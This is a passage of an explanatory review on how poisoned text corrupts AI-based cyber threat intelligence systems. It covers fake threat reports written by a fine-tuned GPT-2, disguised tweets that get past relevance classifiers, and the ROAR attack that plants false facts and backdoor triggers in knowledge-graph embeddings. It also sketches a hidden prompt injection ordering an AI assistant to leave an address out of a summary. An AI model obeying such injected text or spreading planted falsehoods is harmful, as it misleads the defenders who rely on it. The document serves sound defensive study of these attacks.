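# How poisoned text corrupts AI-based cyber-defence systems

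## How security software reads text, and how that text can be poisoned

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit, which organisations share so that others can defend themselves. Much of it is ordinary text, such as a security company's write-up of a break-in, an entry in a vulnerability database or a post on a hacker forum. Software now reads a lot of this text for analysts, extracts facts and uses them to answer questions, raise alarms or block traffic. In what researchers call poisoning, an attacker gets false text into these sources and can thereby change what the software reports.

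### What a security team reads, and why machines read it too

A security operations team monitors an organisation's computers and networks. Its analysts work out which alerts from monitoring tools point to a real intrusion, cut off the machines an intruder has reached, and press for fixes to weak software before somebody exploits it. For many of these decisions, they need to know what has happened elsewhere. A payroll server that connects to an unfamiliar address at night may only be running a backup, but an analyst will treat the connection differently if another company traced a theft to the same address last week. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that organisations that share such findings can improve their own defences as well as those of others.

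Some CTI comes in numbered catalogues. The CVE list gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier, and the ATT&CK framework, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, does the same for attackers' techniques. The rest is prose, and its sources include threat reports, social media posts, news articles and hacker forums, according to *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023). Anything a team gathers from public places, including these catalogues, is called open-source intelligence (OSINT).

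There is far too much of this text to read by hand. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models on CTI tasks, counts more than 200,000 CVE records. The prose reports are also hard to match up because vendors give the same attackers different names. One Russian state-sponsored group is called APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium, depending on who is writing. Analysts learn a lot by comparing these reports. For example, no single report shows that a 2023 campaign using the Magniber ransomware, a 2021 variant and 2017 attacks on South Korea were all part of one operation that ran for six years.

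Nobody has a reliable count of the attacks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites one tally of 11,497 incidents between October 2023 and March 2025 and another of 77,623 attack records over fourteen months. The two tallies clearly measure different things, but a team reading up on either set by hand would fall behind.

The other problem is that a language model learns from text its developers collected before training, which won't include a vulnerability made public last night. Cheng and colleagues argue that no retraining cycle can keep pace with attackers, and that any production CTI system therefore needs retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a search component fetches documents from a store, and the language model answers from them.

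Research interest in language processing for CTI is considerable, and Arazzi and colleagues selected 192 papers for their survey of it. It is harder to establish how far working teams already rely on language models. Cheng and colleagues point to Microsoft Security Copilot as a product that brings language models into live threat analysis, but its availability does not show how many analysts act on its output. Cheng and colleagues also compared ten models under different retrieval methods, and the results show how much the models depend on the documents they receive. With the same models, retrieval methods designed for CTI raised scores by up to 35.2% over a standard method on tasks that link entries across catalogues, and by up to 11.3% on tasks that combine several reports.

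### From a web page to an alert

Arazzi and colleagues describe threat intelligence as a cycle in which an organisation plans what it needs to know, collects raw data, processes it into a usable structure, analyses it, passes on the findings and takes feedback. Software can automate much of the middle of this cycle. To see what happens to a text along the way, suppose a security company publishes a blog post about a criminal group, call it Brass Kettle, which breaks into companies through a flaw in a mail server and sends the stolen files to a certain internet address.

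First, the defender's system collects the post, either through a crawler that visits a list of sites or through a subscription feed that delivers new items. The crawler can confirm that the page came from a site on its list, but not that the break-ins took place.

Next, language-processing software extracts the parts that a machine can use. One component marks the names in the text (the group, the mail server, the address), and another works out how they relate, for instance that Brass Kettle exploits the flaw. The address becomes an indicator of compromise, a trace that defenders can use to recognise an attack. This step can lose context, so a "probably" in the blog post may be missing from the recorded link between two names.

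The system then stores the results, which may go unused for months. The reasoning stage begins when a person or another program asks the system a question. For example, an analyst might ask which groups attack a particular make of mail server, or a detector might check a connection against known bad addresses. The answer may come from a database query, a trained classifier, or a language model that retrieves a few passages and summarises them.

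In the last step, the system opens a ticket, moves an alarm up the queue, or blocks the address. Krawczyk and colleagues count shorter response times among the benefits of automating this step, but automation also removes the analyst who might have questioned the blog post.

### Where false text can lodge

If the post about Brass Kettle is false, the error can settle in four places, and it behaves differently in each.

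A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as links between named things. "Brass Kettle exploits this flaw" is one link, and a query can follow it to every product with the flaw and every company that runs those products. A false link corrupts the results of every query that follows it, including queries about other subjects.

Many systems also keep embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, documents or entities in a graph, so that related items lie close together. Software commonly measures the closeness of two embeddings, treated as vectors u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them: cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which reaches 1 when both point the same way. Cheng and colleagues observe that, even with honest text, reports that nearly match a question can outscore the reports that answer it, because the same attacker goes by several names. The formula also doesn't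 measure whether a text is true, so an attacker can write a false document that lies close to a likely question. Where a system learns its embeddings from the stored facts, false facts can also shift the embeddings of genuine entities.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output. False text affects them when developers include it in the training data. No single weight holds the false claim, and deleting the original page does not change the weights, so somebody has to retrain or repair the model to remove the claim.

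A document store keeps the passages themselves, in readable form, for a language model to retrieve. A false passage can take effect as soon as the store indexes it, without a training run. A defender who finds the passage can delete it, but by then the same blog post may also have added a link to the graph.

### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, is the natural reference for general vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, when in the system's life cycle the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It covers predictive systems, such as malware detectors and spam filters, separately from generative ones, which produce text or other content.

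Several of the attacks in the taxonomy are easy to confuse when the material is text. Suppose that Brass Kettle is real after all, and wants defenders to ignore its address. It has at least four options:

- It can publish pages that describe the address as part of a legitimate backup service, and wait for developers to train a model on them. This is data poisoning: planting false or crafted material in the data from which a system learns.
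- It can get the same pages into a document store or knowledge graph that a system consults when it answers. This is knowledge poisoning, and the model itself stays as it was.
- It can make its traffic look like an ordinary backup. This is evasion. The detector is sound and its training data honest, but the input is in disguise.
- It can hide a line in a web page that orders any AI assistant to leave the address out of its summary. This is prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

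Vassilev and colleagues classify one of these attacks differently. They reserve "poisoning attack" for interference with training, and class the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text instead of typing it into the system. This grouping makes sense in terms of access, since both attacks require control over something the model will read at run time. But the mechanisms differ. A page about a fictitious backup service contains no instructions, so one defence they list, filtering instructions out of third-party text, would leave it untouched. A single planted document can contain both a lie and instructions, in which case the filter would remove only the instructions.

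### What the attacker can reach

The usual attacker in this field can write a blog, post to a forum, upload a file to a malware-sharing service or circulate a vulnerability write-up, but has no login to the defender's network and cannot edit the graph or the model directly. In NIST's terms, they have "training data control" over a small part of what a model learns from, or "resource control" over some of the documents it reads at run time, but they lack "model control".

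Attackers often cannot choose the label on their own material. Someone who uploads a malicious file to a threat intelligence platform controls the file, but antivirus signatures or another outside process determines its label. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning, and consider the restriction a realistic assumption for systems that learn from labelled examples.

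Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what its ordinary interface reveals, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and justify studying white-box attacks as a way to test systems against the worst case. A success rate from a white-box experiment is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider who publishes a blog could achieve.

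Their report calls poisoning attacks in general hard to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training, but it also notes that somebody with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. In the real incidents it describes, the attackers relied on models that kept updating after release. A CTI system has to keep taking in new material because old intelligence quickly loses its value, and to that extent it offers attackers the same opening.

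Once poisoned text is in the system, it must still affect the output for the attack to succeed. In a RAG system, for instance, a false document does nothing unless the search component retrieves it and the model then gives the wrong answer because of it.

### What goes wrong

The most obvious damage is a wrong answer. For example, an analyst asks about Brass Kettle's address and reads that it belongs to a backup service. If a detector relies on the same claim, the team misses an attack. An attacker may also publish reports that label a harmless address as hostile. The resulting false alarms waste analysts' time, and a team that trusts them may block one of its own suppliers.

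Vassilev and colleagues would class the wrong answer and the missed attack as integrity violations, in which the system produces the output the attacker wants. Enough false alarms could amount to an availability breakdown, in which people can no longer get timely and reliable service. Their taxonomy lists two other attacker goals, stealing private information and getting round restrictions on a model's use, which have less to do with false threat reports.

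Poisoning is harder to detect when it affects only a few inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs usually shows up in ordinary performance measures, but targeted poisoning, which changes the output for a few chosen inputs, is notoriously difficult to defend against. Backdoors are even harder to notice. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, so a tester who never enters the trigger sees a normal model.

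Representation corruption is damage to the graph links, embeddings or weights that a system uses to store information about the world. Some papers call it representation poisoning, and the NIST glossary has no entry for either term. In 2021, researchers caused this kind of damage by feeding fake threat reports to a security knowledge graph. A wrong answer affects the person who asked, but corrupted data can keep causing errors, some in places the attacker never considered. For example, a false link between Brass Kettle and a backup company might change the answer to a question about that company's other customers.

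False claims can also spread between organisations that share a feed, because one organisation's conclusions become another's input. A team that receives the same false claim from two partners may take it for independent confirmation, even if both copied it from the same blog post. Deleting the post from one document store doesn't remove those copies or correct any model already trained on the claim. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about the removal of personal data, describe two ways to remove a record from a trained model. The model's owner can retrain it, from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint, or adjust its weights to approximate the result of retraining, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

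## Fabricated threat reports in a security knowledge graph

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained a language model to write fake threat reports, ran a sample through a working extraction system, and queried the resulting knowledge graph. They also asked ten security professionals to tell the fakes from genuine reports, and the professionals accepted most of the fakes as genuine.

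### Teaching a model to write threat reports

They started from a small public version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (weights). GPT-2 had been trained on eight million web pages, so it could write fluent English, but it had seen little specialist security writing. Given some words, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It does this without checking statements against the facts.

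The researchers taught the model the style by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised collection. The collection held 16,000 CVE records from 2019 and 2020, 500 technical reports on advanced persistent threats (APTs, skilled groups that stay inside a victim's network for a long time), and security news. For the news, the paper's preprint lists 1,000 articles from Krebs on Security, a widely read blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, while the conference version lists 500 articles from Krebs and the CyberWire Daily. All of this material was public, and the training took 23 hours, so an attacker with modest means could do the same.

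The researchers first checked the model by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text it has not seen:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. The fine-tuned model reached 35.9, so on average its uncertainty was about that of a choice among 36 equally likely tokens. Ranade and colleagues take this as a sign that it could write plausible text. They also quote a perplexity of 24 for the original GPT-2, but that figure comes from a study of patent claims, and perplexities on different texts are not comparable. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a reader would believe the output, and they put more weight on their test with people.

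To fabricate a report, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of a genuine one and had it generate the rest. One prompt described APT41 as a state-sponsored espionage group. APT41 is Chinese, but the generated text described it as Russian and placed it in Moscow. The rest of the passage was partly true, which makes the false part easier to miss.

Another prompt came from a CVE record about Quiz and Survey Master, a WordPress plugin. According to the real record, all versions before 7.0.1 let an attacker upload files without logging in and then run code on the server. The model kept the product's name but described a different attack on version 1.2.1. A company running version 6 could read the fake and decide it had nothing to fix.

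The researchers picked the opening sentence and the model continued it with statistically likely text, so nobody chose these particular errors. An attacker who wants defenders to ignore one specific server needs more control. In the preprint, the researchers suggest adding a second stage that swaps chosen internet addresses or program names into the generated text, but they left that for future work.

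### From a false sentence to a wrong answer

For the graph experiment, the researchers used a fake report about SolarWinds, a company that sells network-monitoring software. Intruders had had access to SolarWinds' systems for months and could reach its customers' computers. In December 2020, Krebs reported that security experts had taken over an internet domain the intruders used to control those computers and turned it into a "killswitch" against the operation.

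The fake sentence starts with almost the same words, then describes a "killswitch service" in which a malicious user clicks an icon to connect the service page to a target. The description is close to nonsense, but it is grammatical and full of security vocabulary.

Ranade and colleagues put the sentence into a system that members of the team had built earlier to turn malware reports into a graph. Its named entity recogniser, the component that marks names, labelled "SolarWinds hack" as a campaign, and "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack patterns, the graph's term for techniques. A neural network that works from the phrases' embeddings then produced two links:

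- SolarWinds hack → uses → clicks an icon
- SolarWinds hack → uses → connect the service

The system then added both to the graph. So far the software had worked roughly as its builders intended, since the sentence does describe a campaign and some actions, and "uses" is a reasonable link between them. But the components cannot check whether the SolarWinds intruders ever did these things.

The graph already contained genuine information about the campaign, including the Orion software, malicious code and a weak password. Because the fake report used the same name for the campaign, its links attached to the same node as the genuine ones, without replacing any of them. An analyst who looked up a fact they already knew would still find it and would have no reason to suspect the rest.

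The researchers then queried the graph in SPARQL, a language for databases of this kind. In a SPARQL query, `?x` stands for the unknown, and `a` means "is a". The first query asks which campaigns use the technique of clicking an icon:

```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  ?x a CKG:Campaign;
     CKG:uses CKG:clicks_an_icon. }
```

Ranade and colleagues imagine an analyst who wants to know which campaigns relied on click-bait and never mentions SolarWinds. The query returns `Solarwinds_hack`, which is false. The example is a little contrived, because the node `clicks_an_icon` in their demonstration comes from the fake sentence itself. An analyst would have to know the node's name or use a search tool that matched "click-bait" to it.

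The second query is one that an analyst might run on any working day. It asks for the techniques used in the SolarWinds hack, with the `^` sign telling the database to follow the link backwards:

```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  ?x a CKG:Attack-Pattern;
     ^CKG:uses CKG:Solarwinds-hack. }
```

It returns `malicious_code`, `offloading_sensitive_tools`, `connect_the_service_page` and `clicks_an_icon`. Two of the four are false, and the list does not show which two.

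### Ten professionals and 560 judgements

Extraction software can't judge whether a report is true, but the people who use it may be able to. Ranade and colleagues recruited ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters (analysts who search networks for intruders that automatic tools have missed). The participants had two to thirty years of operational experience, with an average of fifteen.

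The test used 56 genuine texts and 56 fakes, each fake generated from the first sentence of a genuine one. No text was longer than 500 words. The researchers split the texts into two sets so that nobody would see a fake next to its original, and each participant labelled 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes as true or false. They worked alone and could not use search engines or other outside sources. Ten people with 56 texts each makes 560 judgements:

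| | Judged true | Judged false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 | 74 | 280 |
| Fake texts | 220 | 60 | 280 |
| All texts | 426 | 134 | 560 |

Participants correctly judged 206 genuine texts true and 60 fakes false. That is 266 of 560 judgements, or 47.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. Ranade and colleagues report the 47.5%, but in the same paragraph they also give the accuracy as 36.8%. The second figure is probably a mistake that leaves out the fakes participants caught, since 206 divided by 560 is 36.8%. It has nevertheless been repeated elsewhere, for instance in The CyberWire's *Misinformation risk and the security community* (2021), a guest article by Ranade for a wider security readership.

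Participants judged 79% of the fakes and 74% of the genuine texts true. They tended to say "true" whatever the text, and someone saying "true" at random three times out of four would have produced similar results. The five-point gap is small enough to be chance (a standard test for two proportions gives p ≈ 0.17, even before allowing for only ten people having made all the judgements). The study therefore shows that this group could hardly tell fakes from genuine reports, but it gives no good evidence that professionals trust fakes more than genuine reports or do worse than guessing.

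A tendency to judge texts true is also sensible at work, where nearly everything in the CVE list or on Krebs's blog is genuine, but it is less useful in a test where half of the texts are fake.

The researchers found that the fakes people caught contained more language errors. Most of the fakes mentioned unrelated products and attack methods, but participants tended to accept them if the sentences read well. They also tended to reject texts that gave little context. They seem to have judged mainly by the writing, and without a search engine they had little else to judge by. A quick search would have exposed the fake that called APT41 Russian.

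Searching helps less when a threat is so new that nobody else has written about it. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) criticise defences that examine only what a report claims for this reason, and add that attackers can imitate the format and terminology of real CTI. Searching also takes time. In the CyberWire article, Ranade roughly estimates that an analyst can research ten pieces of CTI a day, while an automated system can take in a hundred thousand.

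*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, still cites the study for the finding that professionals were equally likely to judge fake and authentic CTI as true. That wording fits the table better than the original paper's introduction, which says the participants labelled "nearly all" of the fakes as true.

### How far the demonstration goes

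In the graph experiment, an existing extraction system turned a machine-written falsehood into links, and ordinary queries then returned it. This is representation corruption, but it is a worked example with only one campaign and two false links. Ranade and colleagues do not report what share of fakes would produce a usable false link.

In the abstract, the researchers also list the corruption of other AI-based defence systems among the attack's adverse impacts. This is an inference that false links should also mislead intrusion detectors and alert generators, because these draw on knowledge graphs. They did not connect a detector to the poisoned graph or train a model on the poisoned text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

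The paper's example of a false alert shows what such a test would need. Suppose a team writes a rule to spot new variants of the SolarWinds attack by looking for techniques that the graph links to the original. If "clicks an icon" is one of them, a lot of harmless office work will partly match the rule. Whether this causes a false alarm depends on how many matches the rule requires and whether an analyst reads the rule before it goes live. Most analysts would probably remove "clicks an icon" on sight. A more plausible false claim, such as a real technique that the SolarWinds attackers never used, would be harder to notice, and the experiment did not include one.

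The team also didn't test delivery. They entered the fake text directly and kept it off the internet. They suggest that an attacker could post such text on Twitter, Stack Overflow, blogs and dark-web forums, where crawlers would collect it. Real events offer some support for this. In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group reported that government-backed attackers had used fake accounts and blog posts about exploits to target security researchers. But those attackers were targeting people, and the case doesn't show that false text reached a knowledge graph. The researchers also cite a case in which altered files on VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, misled intrusion detectors, but the poison was in file samples, and no system had to extract facts from prose.

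### Can newer tests tell real from fake?

GPT-2 was already dated in 2021, and its occasional clumsy sentences gave readers a clue that a report was fake. Ranade and colleagues proposed detectors that look for such errors, but this approach has become less promising as language models write cleaner prose. They also proposed scoring reports on novelty, consistency, provenance and trust.

Huang and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in a larger study, *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*. There was no public dataset for research on detecting fake CTI, so they fine-tuned a language model on security text and used it to generate one. Crowdsourced annotators couldn't recognise the generated reports as fake, whether or not they had a background in computer science.

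This agrees with the 2021 result, using different people and a different generator. It is weaker evidence about working analysts than the number of annotators might suggest. A computer science degree does not provide the experience gained from years of reading threat reports, and a crowdsourcing task leaves out the organisation's logs and the colleagues an analyst could consult at work.

Huang and colleagues also ran existing misinformation detectors on the dataset to set a baseline for later work. Jia and colleagues report their conclusion as a need for multi-step detection. A detector trained on one collection of fakes may learn the writing patterns of the model that produced them. An attacker can remove those patterns and keep the false claims by switching to another model or editing the text by hand. The detector may also flag an accurate report that a security company wrote with a language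 model.

Many CTI systems that collect social media posts first use a classifier to discard posts unrelated to security. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) tried to get irrelevant text past such a classifier.

The researchers started with 31,281 tweets, 11,074 of them about security. For each security tweet, a model with an attention layer, which weights each word by its importance in context, picked out the three most important words. GPT-4o then kept those three words and rewrote the text around them so that it was no longer about security. In one example, a real warning about a remote code execution flaw in Apache MINA, a software library, becomes an announcement of a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module" with a performance rating of 10/10. The new text keeps the abbreviation RCE, the score and something that looks like a CVE number, but describes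 no threat.

Three security professionals, each reading a third of the output, removed 1,340 texts that did not resemble security content. The remaining 9,734 went to a neural network built for sorting tweets, and the researchers also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini as classifiers. They repeated the exercise with excerpts from longer threat reports. The table gives the share of irrelevant texts that each classifier accepted as security-related:

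| Classifier | Tweets, first prompt | Tweets, improved prompt | Report excerpts | Longer excerpts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for tweets | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

GPT-4o accepted three quarters of the disguised tweets, even though it had written texts of this kind itself. The researchers conclude that the classifiers rely on vocabulary and sentence structure and make little use of a text's meaning.

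The 97% figure should be read with care because Shafee and colleagues revised their instructions to GPT-4o until the tweet classifier accepted more than 80% of the results. The attack was therefore tuned against that classifier and not against the two OpenAI models, which may explain part of the difference between the classifier's results and theirs. An outsider would seldom get such feedback from a private system, but the tuning was not essential, since the first prompt already got 87% of its fakes past the classifier. Each fake took a single request to a public chatbot, whereas the 2021 team had needed a day of fine-tuning.

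The false SolarWinds sentence also differs from these fakes because it is about security, so a relevance filter that works correctly should let it through. In another part of the study, closer to the SolarWinds case, the researchers replaced names in genuine tweets with others of the same kind, such as one company for another or "trojan" for "ransomware". The resulting alerts are on topic and probably false, and the tweet classifier accepted 82% of the 23,547 tested. It also accepted 88% of 110,740 paraphrases of genuine tweets, which an attacker could use to bury a real warning under near copies of itself. Better relevance filters wouldn't stop either attack.

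Shafee and colleagues then examined what happens when the accepted fakes become training data. In some CTI systems, alerts that analysts confirm go back into the data for the next version of the classifier. The researchers took the 9,402 irrelevant texts that had fooled the tweet classifier, labelled them as security-related, and added them to its training set over seven rounds. They tracked the F₁ score, which combines precision P (the share of accepted texts that really are about security) and recall R (the share of security texts that the classifier accepts):

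F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

After 500 fakes the score was 0.93, and after 4,500 it was still 0.90. Then it fell faster, to 0.86 after 6,000 and 0.57 after all 9,402. By the end, recall had dropped to 0.49, so the classifier was discarding about half of the genuine security texts.

The slow start is good news for defenders, because an attacker would have to keep up a long campaign and get thousands of texts approved. Fakes made up roughly 29% of the texts labelled as security-related before the score fell below 0.90, and close to half in the last round. The approval step is the least realistic part of the experiment, because the three professionals who had weeded out the poor fakes also stood in for the analysts who confirm alerts. They knew that all the texts were fake, and they only had to say which ones looked like security content. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias. An analyst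 who had to act on an announcement about a configuration module would probably notice that it contained nothing to act on.

A team could avoid much of this by reading only sources it trusts, but it would learn of some threats later. Shafee and colleagues cite earlier work, co-written by two of them, in which tweets mentioned some vulnerabilities up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database published them. They suggest that a bank or hospital may prefer verified reports, while a national security team may accept more false reports in order to monitor forums and the dark web.

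### Taking a false link out again

Once a team knows which links are false, removing them from a graph is simple. In the SolarWinds case, one command would do it:

```
DELETE DATA {
  CKG:Solarwinds_hack CKG:uses CKG:clicks_an_icon .
  CKG:Solarwinds_hack CKG:uses CKG:connect_the_service_page . }
```

The second query would then return only `malicious_code` and `offloading_sensitive_tools`.

Finding the links is the harder part. If the graph records the source of each link, the team can look up everything that came from the fake report. If it doesn't, the team can run the fake text through the extraction system again and see which links come out, provided it still has the text and the same version of the software. Before deleting a link, the team should check whether another report supports it, because a fake report may contain some true statements, as the APT41 sample did. The team also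 has to remove the fake text from the collection, or the false links will return the next time somebody rebuilds the graph.

Correcting the graph does not change what people and programs have already taken from it. If an engineer used the list of SolarWinds techniques to write a detection rule, that rule is in a different system and will keep matching clicks on icons until somebody edits it. A blocked address stays blocked until somebody unblocks it. If the graph software stores conclusions it derived from the false link, the team has to delete or recompute them. Alerts that an analyst confirmed because of the false link may be in a training set for the next version of a classifier.

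The team can review the tickets that false alarms created, but a false link that made an attack look harmless may have left no ticket. To find the attacks it missed, the team would have to run the corrected rules over its old logs, if it has kept them.

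## When a learned model or an agent reasons over a poisoned graph

The queries on the SolarWinds graph could return only links that the software had stored. But security graphs have many gaps. A new vulnerability may have no recorded fix, and the flaw a criminal group uses may be unreported. Some systems therefore train a model on the existing links to predict the missing ones. In such a system, a false link can change the answers to unrelated questions.

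### Predicting a link that nobody recorded

The model gives each entity in the graph an embedding, which works as a position in space, and adjusts the positions until they fit the stored links. TransE, one of the simplest designs, treats a relation as a movement from one position to another. A link runs from a head entity h through a relation r to a tail entity t, and the model scores it by the distance between h + r and t:

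error(h, r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖

A small error means the model scores the link as likely. To predict which flaw Brass Kettle exploits, the system takes the group's position, adds the vector for "exploits", and ranks all known flaws by their distance from the result. The nearest flaw may be one that no report has linked to the group. If Brass Kettle shares tools and victims with another group, training tends to place the two groups close together, so a flaw recorded for one becomes a likely prediction for the other.

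*Uncovering CWE-CVE-CPE Relations with Threat Knowledge Graphs* (2023) applies link prediction to public security catalogues to find unrecorded associations between software products, vulnerabilities and general types of weakness. These predictions are useful when a catalogue is out of date, but they are hard to check because an analyst who doubts one has no source report to consult.

### How one false link moves other answers

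The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. They use two dimensions, where real systems use hundreds. Brass Kettle starts at h = (0, 0), the relation "exploits" is r = (1, 0), and the mail-server flaw that the group really exploits is at t = (1, 0). The prediction is perfect, since h + r lands exactly on t. An attacker then adds a false link, which claims that the group exploits a printer flaw at t′ = (0, 1). The model trains on this link once, moving only h, by 0.2 times the residual (the gap between h + r and t′):

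```
residual of false link:   h + r − t′ = (1, −1)
training step:            h = (0, 0) − 0.2 × (1, −1) = (−0.2, 0.2)
true link afterwards:     h + r − t = (−0.2, 0.2)
error of true link:       √(0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.28   (before: 0)
```

The false link's error has only fallen from 1.41 to 1.13, so the printer flaw is still a poor answer. But Brass Kettle's position has moved, which shifts every prediction that starts from the group, including those about its tools and victims.

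Suppose a third flaw, in a chat program, is at (0.7, 0.3). Before the attack, it was 0.42 from h + r and came second to the mail-server flaw. Now it is 0.14 away and the mail-server flaw is 0.28 away, so the system ranks the chat-program flaw first, even though the attacker never mentioned a chat program.

This is representation corruption in a learned model. Deleting the false link leaves the group at (−0.2, 0.2), and one more training step of the same size on the true link would bring it back only to (−0.16, 0.16).

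In practice, the genuine links offer some protection, because training repeatedly uses them to pull the group back towards its proper place. If the true link and the false one had equal weight and only the group's position h could move, h would settle halfway, with an error of 0.71 on both. A group with forty genuine links should be much harder to shift, so obscure groups and new vulnerabilities, which have few links, are probably the most exposed.

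Researchers had developed attacks on this kind of training before anyone tried them on threat data. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021), Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues added facts that raised a model's confidence in decoy facts and so lowered its confidence in the facts they wanted to suppress. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021), the same team looked for the stored links that most influenced a prediction, then deleted them or replaced one of the entities in them.

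### ROAR: false facts in a cyber-threat graph

In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) tested an attack called ROAR on three kinds of graph, including one about cyber threats. They built the threat graph from CVE reports, ATT&CK and the US National Vulnerability Database, and it held nearly a million facts about 178,000 entities.

An analyst's question often combines several links. One example is how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox (a software package common in small networked devices) and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system works out where in the vector space malware that targets BusyBox should lie, does the same for malware that launches such attacks, takes the overlap, and moves from there to the likely fixes. On the threat graph, the model represented each question as a box in that space and looked for answers in or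 near it. The arithmetic differs from the h + r example, but the positions still come from training on stored facts.

Xi and colleagues removed the facts that directly answered the test questions, so the system had to infer the answers. Without an attack, its first five suggestions included the right answer for at least 99% of the questions.

The attacker in the threat test had a copy of 70% of the graph. Xi and colleagues justify this by pointing out that threat graphs draw on public blogs and news. The attacker also knew which type of embedding the system used, but not the exact model, its training questions or the questions analysts would ask.

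With this knowledge, the attacker trains a substitute system on their copy of the graph. They calculate how the positions of a few entities must change to produce the wrong answer while leaving other answers the same. Then they search for false facts that would cause those changes, and keep only plausible ones, in which the relation joins the kinds of entity it normally joins. The default limit was 100 false facts, about one for every ten thousand genuine ones.

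An attacker who writes malware can also influence the query by making the malware show extra behaviour, which an analyst will observe and include. Xi and colleagues allowed up to two such behaviours as bait, and tested the bait both alone and together with the false facts.

The default target was questions about flaws in Google Chrome. In one version, the attacker wanted a chosen answer to appear whenever a question followed this pattern, which makes the attack a backdoor. In the other, any wrong answer would do. The table gives the share of targeted questions for which the answer in the first column was among the system's top five:

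| Answer measured | Question about | No attack | False facts only | Altered queries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's chosen answer | Vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| The attacker's chosen answer | Mitigation | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| The correct answer | Vulnerability | 98% | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| The correct answer | Mitigation | 91% | 61% | 11% | 6% |

False facts alone put the attacker's answer in the top five for more than half of the questions. They were much less effective at removing the correct answer, which stayed in the top five for 72% of the vulnerability questions, so an analyst who read the whole list might still find it. Altered queries did more damage, probably because the attacker can tailor the change to each question, whereas the false facts have to work for all of them.

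A place in the top five is also a generous measure of success if analysts act on the first suggestion. Xi and colleagues report the mean reciprocal rank as well:

MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/rankᵢ

The score is 1 if an answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On vulnerability questions, false facts alone raised the score of the attacker's answer from 0.04 to 0.39. The 0.97 success rate that the researchers highlight in their introduction comes from the medical task, with both methods combined.

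The attack needs a good copy of the target, and its performance dropped sharply when the attacker had less than about half of the threat graph. Xi and colleagues also gave the attacker a substitute system with a different type of embedding, and concluded that ROAR still worked. That conclusion is fair for the combined attack, which raised the share of vulnerability questions with the chosen answer in the top five by 34 percentage points. With false facts alone, the substitute cut the gain from 50 points to 14. An attacker who can only publish false reports, and has to guess what software reads them, would get a gain closer to 14 points.

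ROAR hardly changed the answers to questions outside its target. On the threat graph, the share of these questions with a correct answer in the top five fell by at most two percentage points. Two older attacks, adapted for comparison, did less damage to the targeted answers and more to the others, lowering that share by up to 11 points. In the Brass Kettle example, unrelated answers changed because nobody tried to prevent it. The ROAR attacker designs the false facts to avoid such changes.

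Xi and colleagues tried two defences. One scores each stored fact by how well it fits the learned positions and removes those that fit worst. Removing 30% of facts instead of 10% cut the success of the false facts by 23 points on vulnerability questions. But the filter also removed genuine facts, and the share of ordinary vulnerability questions with a correct answer in the top five fell from 100% to 93% at 10% removal and 72% at 30%. At the 30% setting, a defender discards about 300,000 facts to catch at most 100 false ones. The filter may have to remove so many partly because the attacker uses a similar score to select the false facts.

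The other defence trains the system on questions that contain bait, paired with their correct answers. It reduced the backdoor attacks, mainly when the training questions contained more bait than the attacker used. It was much less effective against attackers who would accept any wrong answer, and had no effect on false facts, because those do not depend on altered questions.

Xi and colleagues inserted the facts directly into the graph, so their experiment does not test the step from text to graph. They cite the fake threat reports of 2021 as evidence that false information can get in, but the 2021 team got two links into a graph without choosing what they would be. A ROAR attacker would have to write reports from which someone else's software extracts up to a hundred specific facts.

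### Graphs that a language model builds from text

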